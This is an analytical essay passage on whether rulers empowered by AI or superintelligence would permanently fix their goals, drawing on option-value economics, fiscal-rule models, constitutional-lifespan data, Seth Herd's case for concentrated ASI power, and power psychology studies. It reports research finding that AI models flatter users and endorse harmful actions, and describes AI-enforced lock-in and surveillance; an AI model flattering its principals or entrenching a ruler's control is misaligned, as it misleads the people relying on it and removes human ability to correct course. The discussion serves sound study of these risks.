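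A ruler who underestimates how much he will change is therefore less likely to bind himself out of fear of his later self, but more likely to do so when somebody else offers him something in return. If he also overrates his present values, as Quoidbach and colleagues suggest most people do, he will see any later change of mind as corruption rather than improvement. He will then care more about preventing such a change and worry less about being stuck, so the lock will attract him more whether he is acting out of fear or accepting an offer.

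## The value of being able to change course

When a ruler changes his mind in old age, flattery or luxury may have corrupted him, but he may also have learned something. If he has already made his goals permanent, he cannot act on what he has learned. Economists worked out how to measure this loss in the 1970s, during a debate about developing wild land.

### Waiting for information

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied irreversible development of land whose value in its natural state is not yet known. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. An owner who preserves a forest can still clear it later, but clearing it is permanent.

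OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains why a standard cost-benefit analysis, which would compare clearing a forest now with preserving it forever, is too favorable to clearing. The owner could also preserve the forest for now, learn more about it and then decide. Clearing it today is justified only if it is better than waiting, and waiting is usually harder to beat than permanent preservation. The option value is the extra expected benefit of leaving the choice open until more is known. It exists even for someone who does not mind risk, but only if waiting can bring useful information.

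A ruler deciding whether to fix a goal faces the same kind of choice. Suppose he thinks goal A is 60% likely to be right. Fixing it now is worth 100 if A is right and 0 otherwise, so the expected value is 60. If he waits, he will learn which goal is right and can fix that one, but the delay reduces the value by 10. Waiting is worth 90, so he should wait.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it may not reveal the right goal. If it reveals the right goal with probability *r*, and the ruler otherwise fixes A, waiting is worth 50 + 40*r*, which is more than 60 when *r* is above one quarter.

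The result changes if the ruler fears that his values will drift while he waits. Let *q* be the chance that they drift and he then chooses wrongly. Waiting is now worth 100(1 − *q*) − 10, so fixing A at once is better if *q* is more than 0.3. This threshold is lower if he is more confident in A.

| Confidence that A is right | Value of fixing A now | Value of waiting if there is no drift | Chance of drift above which fixing A now is better |
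|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 90 | 30% |
| 75% | 75 | 90 | 15% |
| 85% | 85 | 90 | 5% |
| 95% | 95 | 90 | Fixing A is better even without drift |

The main assumption in the example is that the ruler thinks his goals could be mistaken. This fits a ruler with a deferring goal, who wants whatever he would endorse after thinking. A ruler who wants "this faith forever" and asks for no further justification has nothing to find out about his goal, so waiting would only lose him 10 and expose him to drift. He may still want to be able to change his methods, since he could be wrong about whether schools or taxes do more to keep people in the faith.

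The example also assumes that the ruler can estimate *q*, which requires him to judge in advance which future changes of mind would be errors. If he counts every departure from A as drift, he is in effect treating A as certain, even if he claims to give it a lower probability.

He could also try to make drift less likely. With *q* at 0.4, waiting is worth only 50, and he should fix A. But if he could halve *q* by spending 5 on independent critics and tests of his competence, waiting would be worth 65. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people who are very unsure what they want from the distant future might still want to create stable conditions for deciding. They could set up an institution that resists all change except from a few sources they endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

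Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where delay avoids spending that might prove unnecessary but allows warming that nobody can reverse. A ruler who waits might die or lose a war before he decides. If there is a 40% chance that someone who would choose wrongly replaces him first, the formula again gives 50, so he should lock in A now. Insecure rulers therefore have more reason to hurry than secure ones.

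Some information comes only from experience. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed instead that information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. A ruler may learn little about a religious law until he tries it. But he can try it for twenty years while keeping the power to repeal it, so his need for experience gives him no reason to make it permanent.

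Arrow and Fisher's result is clearest for all-or-nothing choices, but a ruler can bind himself a little or a lot. When choices are a matter of degree, expecting to learn more does not always favour keeping more options open. For example, a firm that expects to learn its product's price before hiring workers may buy more machinery in advance than a firm that expects to learn nothing, even though neither can resell the machinery. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the case for flexibility still holds widely and that the real exceptions are unusual.

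### Limits with discretion inside them

A ruler who expects both to learn and to be tempted could fix some things now and leave the rest to his later self. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) work out how much choice a person deciding today about future saving should leave his later self. The later self will know how urgent his needs are at that time, which nobody knows yet, but he will also be tempted to spend too much.

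Let *θ* be the urgency of current needs, *c* the amount he spends and *k* the amount he saves. The earlier self wants to maximise *θU*(*c*) + *W*(*k*), where *U* and *W* measure the benefits of spending and saving. The later self will maximise *θU*(*c*) + *βW*(*k*), where *β* is less than 1, so he will give the future less weight than the earlier self wants. The lower *β* is, the stronger his temptation to spend.

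Suppose a ruler has a treasury of 100, *U* and *W* are natural logarithms, *β* is 0.8, and *θ* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The best rule caps his spending at 55.6 and lets him choose any amount up to that.

| Urgency | What the ruler wants now | What his later self would spend if free | What his later self spends under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
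| 1.0 | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| 1.25 | 55.6 | 61.0 | 55.6 |
| 1.5 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 55.6 |

No level of urgency could justify spending more than 60, so a ban on spending above that does the ruler no harm. Lowering the limit further hurts him in the worst emergencies but helps him more by restraining him in lesser ones. The best limit is the right amount to spend at an urgency of 1.25, the average urgency of the cases in which the limit restrains him. Below the limit, he accepts that his later self will overspend a little, because a stricter rule would also prevent him from responding to real needs.

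The limit should be tighter when the temptation is stronger, which means when *β* is lower. If *β* is 0.6, the limit falls to 51.7. If *β* is 0.5 or less, the ruler should fix spending at 50 and leave his later self no discretion.

Amador and colleagues prove that the best arrangement always includes a limit of this kind and in many cases needs nothing else. They suggest that the same reasoning could justify constitutional spending caps, since governments tend to value public spending more than citizens do. In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov later corrected two of the results and showed that the best arrangement can include a penalty that wastes resources. A ruler might therefore do better to penalize some choices than to forbid them.

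He faces this trade-off only because nobody else can check how urgent his needs are. If an outsider could, the ruler could write a rule that allowed extra spending only in real emergencies. Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, find that if checking takes few enough resources, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause, which lets the later self exceed the limit after someone has verified his reasons.

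AI enforcers could easily check many conditions, such as whether an enemy had invaded or a harvest had failed, and suspend a limit on spending until the crisis was over. Checking whether a ruler had good reason to lose his faith would be much harder, because the enforcers would need a standard for good reasons. If he had been sure enough of such a standard to write it down, he could have told them to apply it from the start.

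### When new information lasts

The result about limits extends to many years if one year's needs don't help predict the next year's. But needs often last, as in a long war. Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks*, study what happens when a government with high spending needs this year is likely to have them next year too. They wanted to understand fiscal rules, such as limits on debt or deficits, which 80 countries had in 2009, up from 7 in 1990.

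If spending needs are temporary, later governments would choose the best original rule again, provided they chose before learning their own needs, but if needs persist, they would want to change it. With persistent needs, the best original rule loosens the next year's limit after high spending. This discourages a government with low needs from pretending that they are high. Such a government expects its needs to stay low, and it knows in advance that it would overspend under a loose limit and that it would waste the most if its needs were low.

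The threat works only if someone carries it out. But by the following year it has served its purpose, and the new government would prefer a tight limit, so the founder would have to bind that government to a rule it had good reason to change. In the model, a long run of high needs can even force the government to build up as much debt as it can bear.

A ruler who learns something about his goals will usually go on believing it. If old manuscripts convince him that his religious law rests on a forged verse, he will probably still think so next year. He may therefore want to revise the limits themselves, as well as his choices within them. Halac and Yared also show that the best rule for governments that can reset their limits each period, before they learn their needs, is a debt limit that depends only on the current debt and the previous period's needs. A ruler could similarly review his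 limits every ten years and have any change take effect after a delay. He would lose the benefit of the threat, but no old rule would bind him permanently.

### A few permanent prohibitions

The models suggest that a ruler should lock in a few prohibitions and leave his other goals open. Suppose he is 60% sure that his religion should stay official and 97% sure that no government should ever massacre the religion's followers. If both questions have the same stakes and losses from delay as in the first example, waiting is worth 90 for each. Locking in the religion's status is worth only 60, so he should leave it open, but banning the massacres is worth 97, so he should do that now.

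Finnveden and colleagues expect many groups to agree that certain catastrophes must not happen even once. They suggest a permanent ban on using weapons that could destroy civilisation, and perhaps another on locking in bad and inflexible values. A permanent ban can also keep options open. For example, an enforced ban on destroying the last copies of a scripture would let later generations decide whether to believe it.

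The saving models assume that the ruler knows which way temptation will push him. With religion he may not know, since he could start persecuting unbelievers as easily as he could lose his faith. He might then prevent any government from banning the religion or forcing anyone to join it.

Limits like these would disappoint a ruler who wanted the religion to flourish, because his descendants could obey every prohibition while the temples emptied. Partial binding suits a ruler who is unsure of his larger goals, but one who is certain of them would rather lock in everything.

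### Situations the author did not foresee

Even a ruler who is certain of his goal has to put it into words, and circumstances may change in ways those words do not cover. Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph. *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (2018) discusses laws that interpreters regard as almost impossible to amend, including the US Constitution and the Sherman Antitrust Act. It cites Justice William O. Douglas's view that no drafter, however careful, can anticipate every contingency.

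Iran's revolutionary government ran into this problem with religious law. On 1 January 1988, Ali Khamenei, then president, said in a sermon that, according to Ayatollah Khomeini, an Islamic government has authority only within the framework of God's laws (Los Angeles Times, *Asserting His Authority, Khomeini Rewrites Koran*). Khomeini, the supreme leader and founder of the Islamic Republic, publicly rebuked him.

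In his reply, translated in Iran Data Portal's *Letter to President Khamenei* (1988), Khomeini wrote that government was one of the primary laws of Islam and outranked secondary ones, including those on prayer, fasting and the pilgrimage to Mecca. The government could demolish a mosque to build a road, cancel its own contracts with the people, or temporarily stop the pilgrimage if the country's interests required it. He argued that under Khamenei's view the state would have no authority to conscript soldiers, control currency, collect customs duties or regulate prices. Iran was then in the eighth year of its war with Iraq.

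Khomeini still claimed to serve Islam, but he would not let the detailed rules of religious law decide how. If he was right about what Khamenei's reading implied, AI enforcers holding his government to it would have refused to conscript soldiers during a war. Khomeini's argument also served his own interests, since he had the final say on what the interests of Islam required. A ruler devoted to a body of law may therefore want to override it, though we can't tell from this episode how much of that wish came from necessity and how much from a desire for power.

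Iran's 1979 constitution, which Khomeini had approved, contained no procedure for amending it. In 1989 he ordered a revision anyway, and the new text described the leader's authority as absolute. It also added an amendment procedure that kept Islam's official status unalterable, as it had been in the 1979 text. The revision thus left the general aim fixed but gave the leader more freedom in how to pursue it.

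### How long constitutions last

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traced 792 constitutional systems in independent states from 1789 to 2006. It estimated that half last no more than 18 years and that only 19% reach 50 years.

To measure how easy each constitution was to amend, they estimated how its procedures affected the chance of an amendment, holding other factors at their averages. Constitutions one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for those one standard deviation harder. The follow-up book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), names flexibility as one of three design features that can help a constitution endure, along with detail and the inclusion of many groups.

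Their explanation is that a leader who finds a constitution in his way will often amend it if he can and replace it if he cannot. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. In the 1990s, a later president instead obtained an amendment that let him run again, and the 1988 constitution survived.

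Part of this result follows from how the researchers count. If a country rewrites its constitution through the official amendment process, they treat the old one as surviving, but if it makes the same changes another way, they record a replacement. This measure is bound to make rigid constitutions look less durable. Amendment rules also mattered less than they had seemed to in later work by Ginsburg and Melton. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All* (2014) reports that a country's "amendment culture", meaning how readily it amends its constitutions, predicts constitutional change better than the formal rule does. The US Constitution is an exception to the original finding, since it is very hard to amend but has lasted more than two centuries, partly because judges have reinterpreted it.

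A constitution can also last because later generations can drop its founders' goals. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports Ginsburg and Melton's view that Norway's constitution lasted 200 years because it was easy to change. Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted even 100. The 1814 text made Lutheranism the state religion and barred Jews from the country. Norway lifted the ban on Jews in 1851 and removed the clause on the state religion in 2012. The constitution's long life would therefore do little to reassure a ruler who wanted his religion to stay official forever.

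### Flexibility under AI enforcement

The evidence about lifespans comes from constitutions that people enforce. Elkins and colleagues argue that a constitution restrains a leader when citizens and officials can recognise a violation and expect one another to resist it. When too few of them do, a leader like Vargas can throw out even a rigid constitution. AI enforcers could stop such a leader without citizens having to coordinate, so a rigid constitution enforced by AI might last at least as long as a flexible one.

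Wars and new technologies would still create the kind of unforeseen situations that made leaders replace rigid constitutions, but nobody could escape a bad rule by breaking it. A ruler who cared only about how long his text lasted would therefore have less reason to make it flexible, but one who worried about having made a mistake would have more, because later generations could no longer correct it by starting again.

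AI could help officials interpret fixed goals in new situations. They could consult the institution's stored original AI or perhaps, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest, a digital copy of a founder's mind. This would remove much of the practical case against fixed goals.

It would not show them whether the founder's goals had been right, or which version of him to consult. In lectures in 1970, Khomeini described Islamic government as the rule of divine law, with rulers bound by the Quran and the Prophet's example. If officials in 1988 could have consulted a copy of his mind from 1970, it might have sided with Khamenei.

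## Whether a ruler with secure power would change aims

If a ruler can revise his goals but never does, they are as fixed as if an unrepealable law had set them. The freedom to revise them is worth something to him only if he sometimes reconsiders, and other people have reason to welcome it only if he tends to change for the better. A cruel ruler might never change, and a kind one might become cruel. These outcomes are hardest to predict for a ruler whose power no rival can threaten, because nobody has ever been in that position.

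### The case that security improves rulers

The most detailed argument for optimism is Seth Herd's *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (August 2026). ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than any human. Herd argues that a fairly decent person who controlled an obedient ASI and had no rivals would probably become a better person over time.

Herd accepts that power has often made people worse, but he blames the struggle to get and keep it. Most monarchs risked death, and sometimes the torture of their families, if they lost the throne. Others were cruel because they profited from it. Russian nobles would have impoverished themselves by freeing their serfs, and some of the worst abuses came from nobles facing ruin. (Herd says he learned about serfdom entirely by asking AI models.) Rulers also acted on false information. One Soviet regional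 chief promised Khrushchev to triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Herd thinks that under dictatorships, famines caused by mismanagement have killed at least ten times as many people as malice has, though the ratio depends on how one counts deaths that a ruler did not want but accepted.

A ruler with an obedient ASI would have nobody to fear, could make his subjects rich at almost no cost, and could ask for the truth whenever he wanted. Herd believes that most people wish others at least slightly more good than harm, which would be enough to make the ruler generous when generosity cost him so little. Over decades or centuries, he would also hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and would almost certainly ask his AI whether they had a point.

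Herd doubts that such a ruler would bind himself, because he would lose freedom and is already secure. This reason doesn't apply to restrictions on other people. A ruler could, for example, forbid everyone else to change the official religion without giving up any of his own freedom. One of the futures Herd considers fairly good is locked into traditional values of some kind, with everyone happy.

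Herd puts the chance of good to very good outcomes under one such ruler at 90–99%. For the people most likely to gain control of AGI, he puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1–10%. His exceptions include a sadist whom no amount of safety or joy would improve, and a basically good ruler who makes a huge moral mistake, such as failing to recognise that some AI systems are sentient, and never corrects it. A ruler might also want something strange, like an empty universe to be alone in, or insist on adulation. Herd stresses that these are uncertain guesses. He would prefer that nobody build AGI until people have better plans, and he defends a single ruler mainly as less dangerous than giving many people AI that can invent new weapons.

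### Better behaviour with the same aims

In the written debate that led to the essay, Herd's opponent pointed out that King Leopold II was good to Belgians while his regime in the Congo was horrific, and concluded that rulers treat people worse the more power they have over them. But Leopold also profited from the Congo's rubber, so the example fits Herd's explanation as well. The opponent added that the early United States did not need Native Americans' labour and still treated them terribly. Settlers did want their land, though. Neither case shows what a ruler would do to people who had nothing he needed and could not threaten him.

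Another critic objected that hurting people for a little profit or pleasure is what evil people do, so a ruler does not become good when the profit disappears. Herd replied that even powerful people usually have more empathy than sadism, and that this is enough for the future to be good on average.

Even if Herd is right about this, the ruler's aims need not have changed. A ruler who persecuted unbelievers because he feared a revolt might stop once nobody could revolt, yet still want his religion to be official forever. Herd predicts in his essay that rulers will refine their beliefs and therefore their values. But in the discussion that followed, he said he did not expect anyone to change their values, and that the average person's existing values would produce good results when combined with great power and intelligence. If so, a secure ruler could treat people well for a million years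 without reconsidering his original goal.

A ruler with secure power would still have some motives for control. Many physically safe people worry about what others think of them, and a ruler might shape his subjects' beliefs to keep their admiration. Herd answers that the easiest way to win admiration is to give people what they want. He grants that a ruler could have his AI engineer the admiration directly, but thinks this need not be very harmful in itself.

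### Comfort and early choices

One reply to Herd is that comfort makes people complacent. People often examine their lives only after something has gone wrong and distractions have stopped working, and a ruler with an ASI would never run out of distractions. The critic imagines a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for, and who faces difficulties and matures mentally only if he asks to. He would be unlikely to grow into the best version of himself. An adult ruler starts with more knowledge and self-control, but he would still have to want the discomfort of being wrong.

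Herd expects boredom and curiosity to change the ruler's aims eventually. He finds it hard to imagine someone choosing a dull or spiteful future and never reconsidering, and asks whether humans can really hold a grudge for centuries. But a future that bores Herd may suit the person who chose it, and his critic compares him to a Christian who cannot imagine that anyone would go forever without trying to worship God.

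The ruler might also change himself before he asks for help with moral reflection. He could have his AI remove his doubts, make him permanently content or strengthen his faith, and afterwards he might not want to reconsider anything. A small daily chance that he starts to reflect would not add up to near certainty over time if an earlier request could reduce that chance to zero. Herd considers deliberate self-blinding an act of weakness, unlikely in someone with the personality to seize control. But a ruler who asks to feel calmer or more resolute may not think of it as blinding himself.

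### Who reaches supreme power

In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill argues that the power-seekers likely to become global dictators are more likely than average to have "dark tetrad" traits: sadism, narcissism, psychopathy (roughly, callousness and lack of remorse) and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). He thinks such a dictator would be more likely than an average person to cause extremely bad outcomes, such as the torture of enemies for entertainment.

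Herd agrees that malevolent people are overrepresented in positions of power, but he thinks that less than 1% of humanity, and maybe much less, is plainly sadistic towards most beings. How reassuring this is depends on how much more likely sadists are than other people to reach supreme power. If 1% of people are sadists and they are ten times as likely to reach it, about 9% of supreme rulers will be sadists. If they are fifty times as likely, about a third will be.

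Nobody has measured that ratio. The political scientists Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros compared experts' ratings of 14 autocrats with ratings of other political leaders, and the autocrats scored higher on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. However, the experts knew how the autocrats had governed, so they may have inferred these traits from the repression that the traits were supposed to explain. Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined earlier studies and found that in ordinary organisations, psychopathic traits correlate only weakly with becoming a leader, at about 0.07. But seizing a country probably selects for ruthlessness much more strongly than winning a promotion does.

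Dark traits make a ruler less likely to improve, since someone who feels little for his victims has less reason to regret what he did to them. These traits do not make him more likely to lock in his goals, however. A narcissist may want his monuments to stand forever, but a manipulative ruler who cares mostly about his own advantage has good reason to stay free to change his goals.

### Experiments on power

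Psychologists usually study power by giving people a small amount of it, for example by putting one participant in charge of a task or asking people to recall a time when they had power over someone. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 such results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants in total. On average, power had no significant effect on how much people helped, gave or cooperated, but its effect varied with whether others could see them.

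| Could others see the behaviour? | Number of results | Effect of power on generosity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10 | +0.75 | 0.32 to 1.17 |
| No | 13 | −0.37 | −0.76 to 0.02 |
| Not specified | 83 | −0.11 | −0.27 to 0.06 |

The effects are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that people with more power behaved more generously. Power also increased generosity by 0.72 when the request stressed how helping would benefit the helper, but had no clear effect when it stressed the benefit to others. One explanation is that people with power are generous when it improves their reputation. A ruler without rivals doesn't need a good reputation to survive, although he may enjoy one. The exact sizes are uncertain, because many individual results in the appendix by Zhu and colleagues have confidence intervals with the opposite sign to the effects themselves.

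A larger review, led by Tyler Sabey of Arizona State University, covered more than 400 papers and nearly 270,000 people. According to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), people with power felt more pride and happiness and less fear, as Herd would expect. But power increased their attention to rewards more than it reduced their attention to threats, and Herd's argument depends mainly on threats disappearing. Power went together with more helping and speaking up, but also with more aggression, risk-taking and sexual harassment. Sabey concludes that power magnifies the tendencies people already have. If that holds for rulers, security would make kind rulers act more kindly and cruel ones more cruelly, rather than improving rulers in general.

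Other reviews and experiments disagree about whether power makes people behave better or worse. *Differentiating the Effects of Power and Status on Unethical Behavior*, which combined 132 samples, found that people with more power behaved less ethically, while people with more status behaved more ethically. A dictator can have complete power without status, since the people he rules may despise him. But *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) found that power encouraged good deeds more than status did when those deeds could not raise a person's status.

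In 2015 experiments by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues, leaders divided real money between themselves and their followers, and could take more for themselves by shrinking the group's total. Leaders with more followers and more discretion did this more often. People who scored high on honesty took less at first, but power affected them too as the game went on. This is some of the best evidence against Herd, because the experiments followed people over time and nobody could remove the leaders. However, the leaders were still competing with their followers for a limited sum, and an ASI would make that competition unnecessary.

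Evidence from real governments has a similar limitation. The economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found in audits of Brazilian municipalities that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less public money than mayors in their final term, which suggests that having to answer to voters restrains politicians. But a final-term mayor has only a few years to enrich himself before he loses power, while Herd's ruler has no reason to hurry.

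Some findings support Herd's premises. Across many experiments, a sudden shortage of money increased unethical economic behaviour by about 0.24 standard deviations, and physical deprivation such as hunger increased it by 0.39. Low social class made almost no difference, so immediate hardship seems to matter more than long-term poverty. *Paths to the Light and Dark Sides of Human Nature* combined data from 75,546 people and found that those who felt free to direct their own lives acted more generously, while those who felt controlled did more harm. Much of that evidence is correlational, and none of it shows that freedom keeps improving people once nobody can refuse them anything.

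Two reported effects of power shrank in later experiments, which is further reason for caution. One early study reported that feeling powerful improved golf putting and dart throwing by 0.71 standard deviations, but *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* found an improvement of only 0.09, which could easily be chance. *When those who know do share* reported three experiments on whether power makes people keep useful information from their group. In the first, powerful participants shared more than the others when given a group goal or an individual goal, but less when given a task goal (an average of 0.80 important facts, against 1.71). The correlation behind this apparent corruption fell from 0.24 in the first experiment to 0.14 in the second and 0.09 in the third.

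Participants in most of these experiments held power for an hour or less and then returned to lives in which other people could punish them. The experiments also measured how people used their power, but seldom whether their goals changed. The results give some reason to doubt that power generally improves people, but they cannot show how a century of complete security would affect anyone's goals.

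### Honest and flattering advisers

Herd's ruler also needs an adviser who tells him the truth. Herd concedes that current AI flatters users and agrees with them far too readily, but he does not expect this to last. He thinks an AI capable of superhuman strategy must be good at telling truth from imagination, and so would be unlikely to flatter by accident. The ruler would have to ask for flattery, and he would remember asking.

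But an AI system trained on people's approval can slant its answers even when it has the correct information. In a study published in *Science* in 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or other harm. In experiments with about 2,400 people, a single exchange with a flattering model about a personal conflict made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. They still rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more.

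Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots. Flattering chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the flattering chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the challenging ones as highly biased. A ruler might therefore pick a flattering adviser without asking for flattery, because that adviser seemed more sensible than the alternatives. His views could then change a great deal by becoming more extreme, while he became less likely to reverse them.

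These experiments measured the effects of short conversations on ordinary people, who could also talk to friends and colleagues willing to disagree with them. A ruler might consult the same AI adviser for decades while surrounded by courtiers who agree with everything he says. But he could also order an adviser built to be honest, and he would have far more resources than Cheng's participants to check that it was. Herd admits that people tend to avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this could lead a ruler to explicitly tell his AI to flatter him. He treats this as one reason to expect some loose lock-in in the short term.

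Even an honest AI adviser has to decide what to bring up. It might point out that the ruler contradicted himself yesterday and offer to help him reconcile the two statements, or it might tell him, truthfully, that he would feel more fulfilled if he studied Confucianism or Christianity. Both suggestions could be accurate and still lead him to different goals. If he reflects mainly with one AI system, the company or engineers who decided how it starts such conversations may have more influence over his final goals than anything he believed when he took power.

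### Whether reflection happens and where it leads

MacAskill and the philosopher Fin Moorhouse are more doubtful than Herd that powerful people would reflect at all. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they suggest that most people today in effect have fixed-content goals rather than deferring ones, because they want particular things and do not act as if they were deeply ignorant about morality.

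A ruler with secure power might reflect on his aims only within limits. Politicians already choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is mistaken. A religious ruler could ask an ASI to work out what his faith requires and forbid it to question the faith. He might also reject conclusions that he would eventually reach himself. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone who is buying his partner a birthday present and suspects that, after countless years of thought, he would see no justification for favouring the partner over strangers. Few people would cancel the present for that reason. An argument that would convince a person after a million years of thinking may also fail to persuade him in an afternoon, just as a Sumerian priest would struggle to see why online privacy matters.

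Outside pressure has often changed people's views when reflection did not. In 1890, after years of pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage, which most Mormons now disapprove of. No government could press a ruler with uncontested power in this way, which is part of what MacAskill means when he says that a dictator need not justify his views to anyone. Without outside pressure, a ruler is less likely to change for the better, but also less likely to be pushed into something worse.

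The strongest part of Herd's case is that generosity would be cheap for such a ruler, but wealth has not made people as generous as one might expect. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, they could give away $800 billion a year without reducing their fortunes, but they give about $50 billion, or 6% of that. A ruler could also have selfish wishes that never run out, such as for more galaxies or more shrines to himself. Herd can reply that very little generosity would be enough, because even 1% of an enormously larger economy could make everyone richer than anyone is today. But the ruler could give that much away without changing any of his other goals.

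If a ruler does reflect, his starting point may still matter. Herd expects most people to end up with something like libertarian utilitarianism, which would let everyone live freely and happily while the ruler kept a large share of resources for his own projects. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much less agreement, because slight differences in how two people reflect could lead them to very different views over time. Even two utilitarians who cared only about pleasant experiences could disagree about which experiences were best and which kinds of minds should have them.

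MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument does not depend on whether moral truths exist. If they do, the correct view may strike most people as alien, and a ruler might avoid learning it, or learn it and not care. If they do not, there is no guarantee that different people would reach the same conclusions after reflection. If their conclusions differed, the result would depend on who the dictator was and how he chose to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of their readers expected even a global dictator to work out what was good and pursue it.

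Part of the disagreement comes from different standards for a good future. Herd asks whether the people living in it, and the most thoughtful people alive now, would approve of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether it achieves most of the value it could. A ruler who never changed his aims might make everyone rich and safe but fill most of the galaxy with shrines. That future could meet Herd's standard and fall far short of MacAskill and Moorhouse's.

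## How goals could become fixed without a single decision

A ruler who never thinks about the distant future may still take steps that settle it. In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill calls one way this could happen "lock-in escape velocity". He imagines leaders of a new world government who can make it very likely that they stay in power for ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, and the twenty to secure another forty. They may stay in power forever, even though they only ever plan for the next period.

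Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each period. If every period lasted ten years, they would have a 35% chance of keeping power for a century and practically no chance of keeping it for ten thousand years. If the first period lasted ten years and each later one was twice as long as the last, they would have a 35% chance of keeping power for ten periods, or 10,230 years. To stay in power indefinitely, they would also have to reduce the risk per period. If they halved it each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

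A ruler could start extending his time in power before AGI exists. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a dictator who secures ten years in power, uses them to prepare for twenty more, and is still in office when AGI arrives. MacAskill concludes that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology to make a regime permanent. He thinks the American founders may turn out to have passed such a point with some of their values. Those values have survived in modified form for more than two centuries and could last far longer if the United States develops superintelligence first and builds AI-enforced institutions based on them.

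Control can also deepen over time. A religious ruler might begin by having AI police report plots against him. After a plot in a seminary, he has them license preachers. Years later, engineers train new police systems on the old systems' records, and the new systems treat any criticism of the official religion as a warning sign. Each step had a security reason, and nobody ordered that the religion last forever. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar danger, in which individually reasonable choices to hand decisions to AI could together weaken the institutions through which people revise objectives. But calling the result irreversible still requires explaining why people could not realistically restore those institutions.

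### Why the early steps are attractive

Finnveden and colleagues give three reasons why gradual lock-in is easier to start than a permanent constitution. The ruler can spread the expense over time, begin before all the technology exists, and decide later what to lock in. A ruler who could not write down his goals precisely enough for AI enforcers could put off that decision for centuries while making himself more secure.

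He may need that security to survive the upheavals that AGI could bring. If wars and shifts of power came fifty times as often, a ruler with thirty years to live would face as much upheaval as would normally occur in 1,500 years. To die peacefully in office, he would need a regime more durable than almost any in history. Other people might support some of his precautions for their own reasons. MacAskill notes, for example, that widespread surveillance could also help prevent catastrophes such as bioweapon attacks.

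Surveillance is likely to become much cheaper. In 2022, renting eight advanced AI chips cost about $10 an hour, and Finnveden and colleagues estimate that together they probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. Using that much hardware to watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. If it fell tenfold per decade, the same hardware would cost about $880 a year after twenty years and $88 after thirty. A dominant ruler might not need to watch everyone so closely, as long as he monitored weapons research and space travel.

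Wealth makes any given expense easier to bear. Suppose stability costs 20, and the benefit of consumption rises with its logarithm. Paying 20 out of 100 then hurts about 110 times as much as paying it out of 10,000. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) call safety "a luxury" and use this kind of reasoning to argue that richer societies will sacrifice more consumption to reduce the risk of extinction. The argument doesn't fit a ruler who values each additional shrine equally, however rich he is. But if he cares about the distant future as much as the present, Finnveden and colleagues expect him to value stability even more highly, since most of the resources he could ever use are in space.

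Measures that protect a ruler during his own lifetime could also make his goals last much longer with little extra effort. To be safe while he lives, he might set up central enforcement of treaties and reorganise the government so that it can continually check its most important AI systems. Suppose this takes 100 units of resources, and making the arrangement last a thousand years takes another 5. Once he has spent the 100 on his own safety, he only has to value the next thousand years at more than 5 units to extend the arrangement. A faint wish to be remembered might then be enough, although Finnveden and colleagues caution that other drawbacks could grow as he aims for greater stability.

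### A choice that has to happen only once

Most rulers might decline to lock anything in. Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, argues that lock-in could still happen, because a society that rejects it keeps getting chances to change its mind, and a few years under a government that favours it could be enough to make it permanent.

Let *p* be the chance each year that someone makes an irreversible choice to lock in goals. If *p* stays constant, the chance that society is still open after *T* years is

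(1 − *p*)^*T*

With *p* at 0.1%, this is about 37% after 1,000 years and 0.005% after 10,000. The yearly chance would be roughly 0.1% if a new ruler took over every twenty years and one in fifty chose lock-in. Lock-in would eventually become almost certain even if the other forty-nine all valued their freedom to change course.

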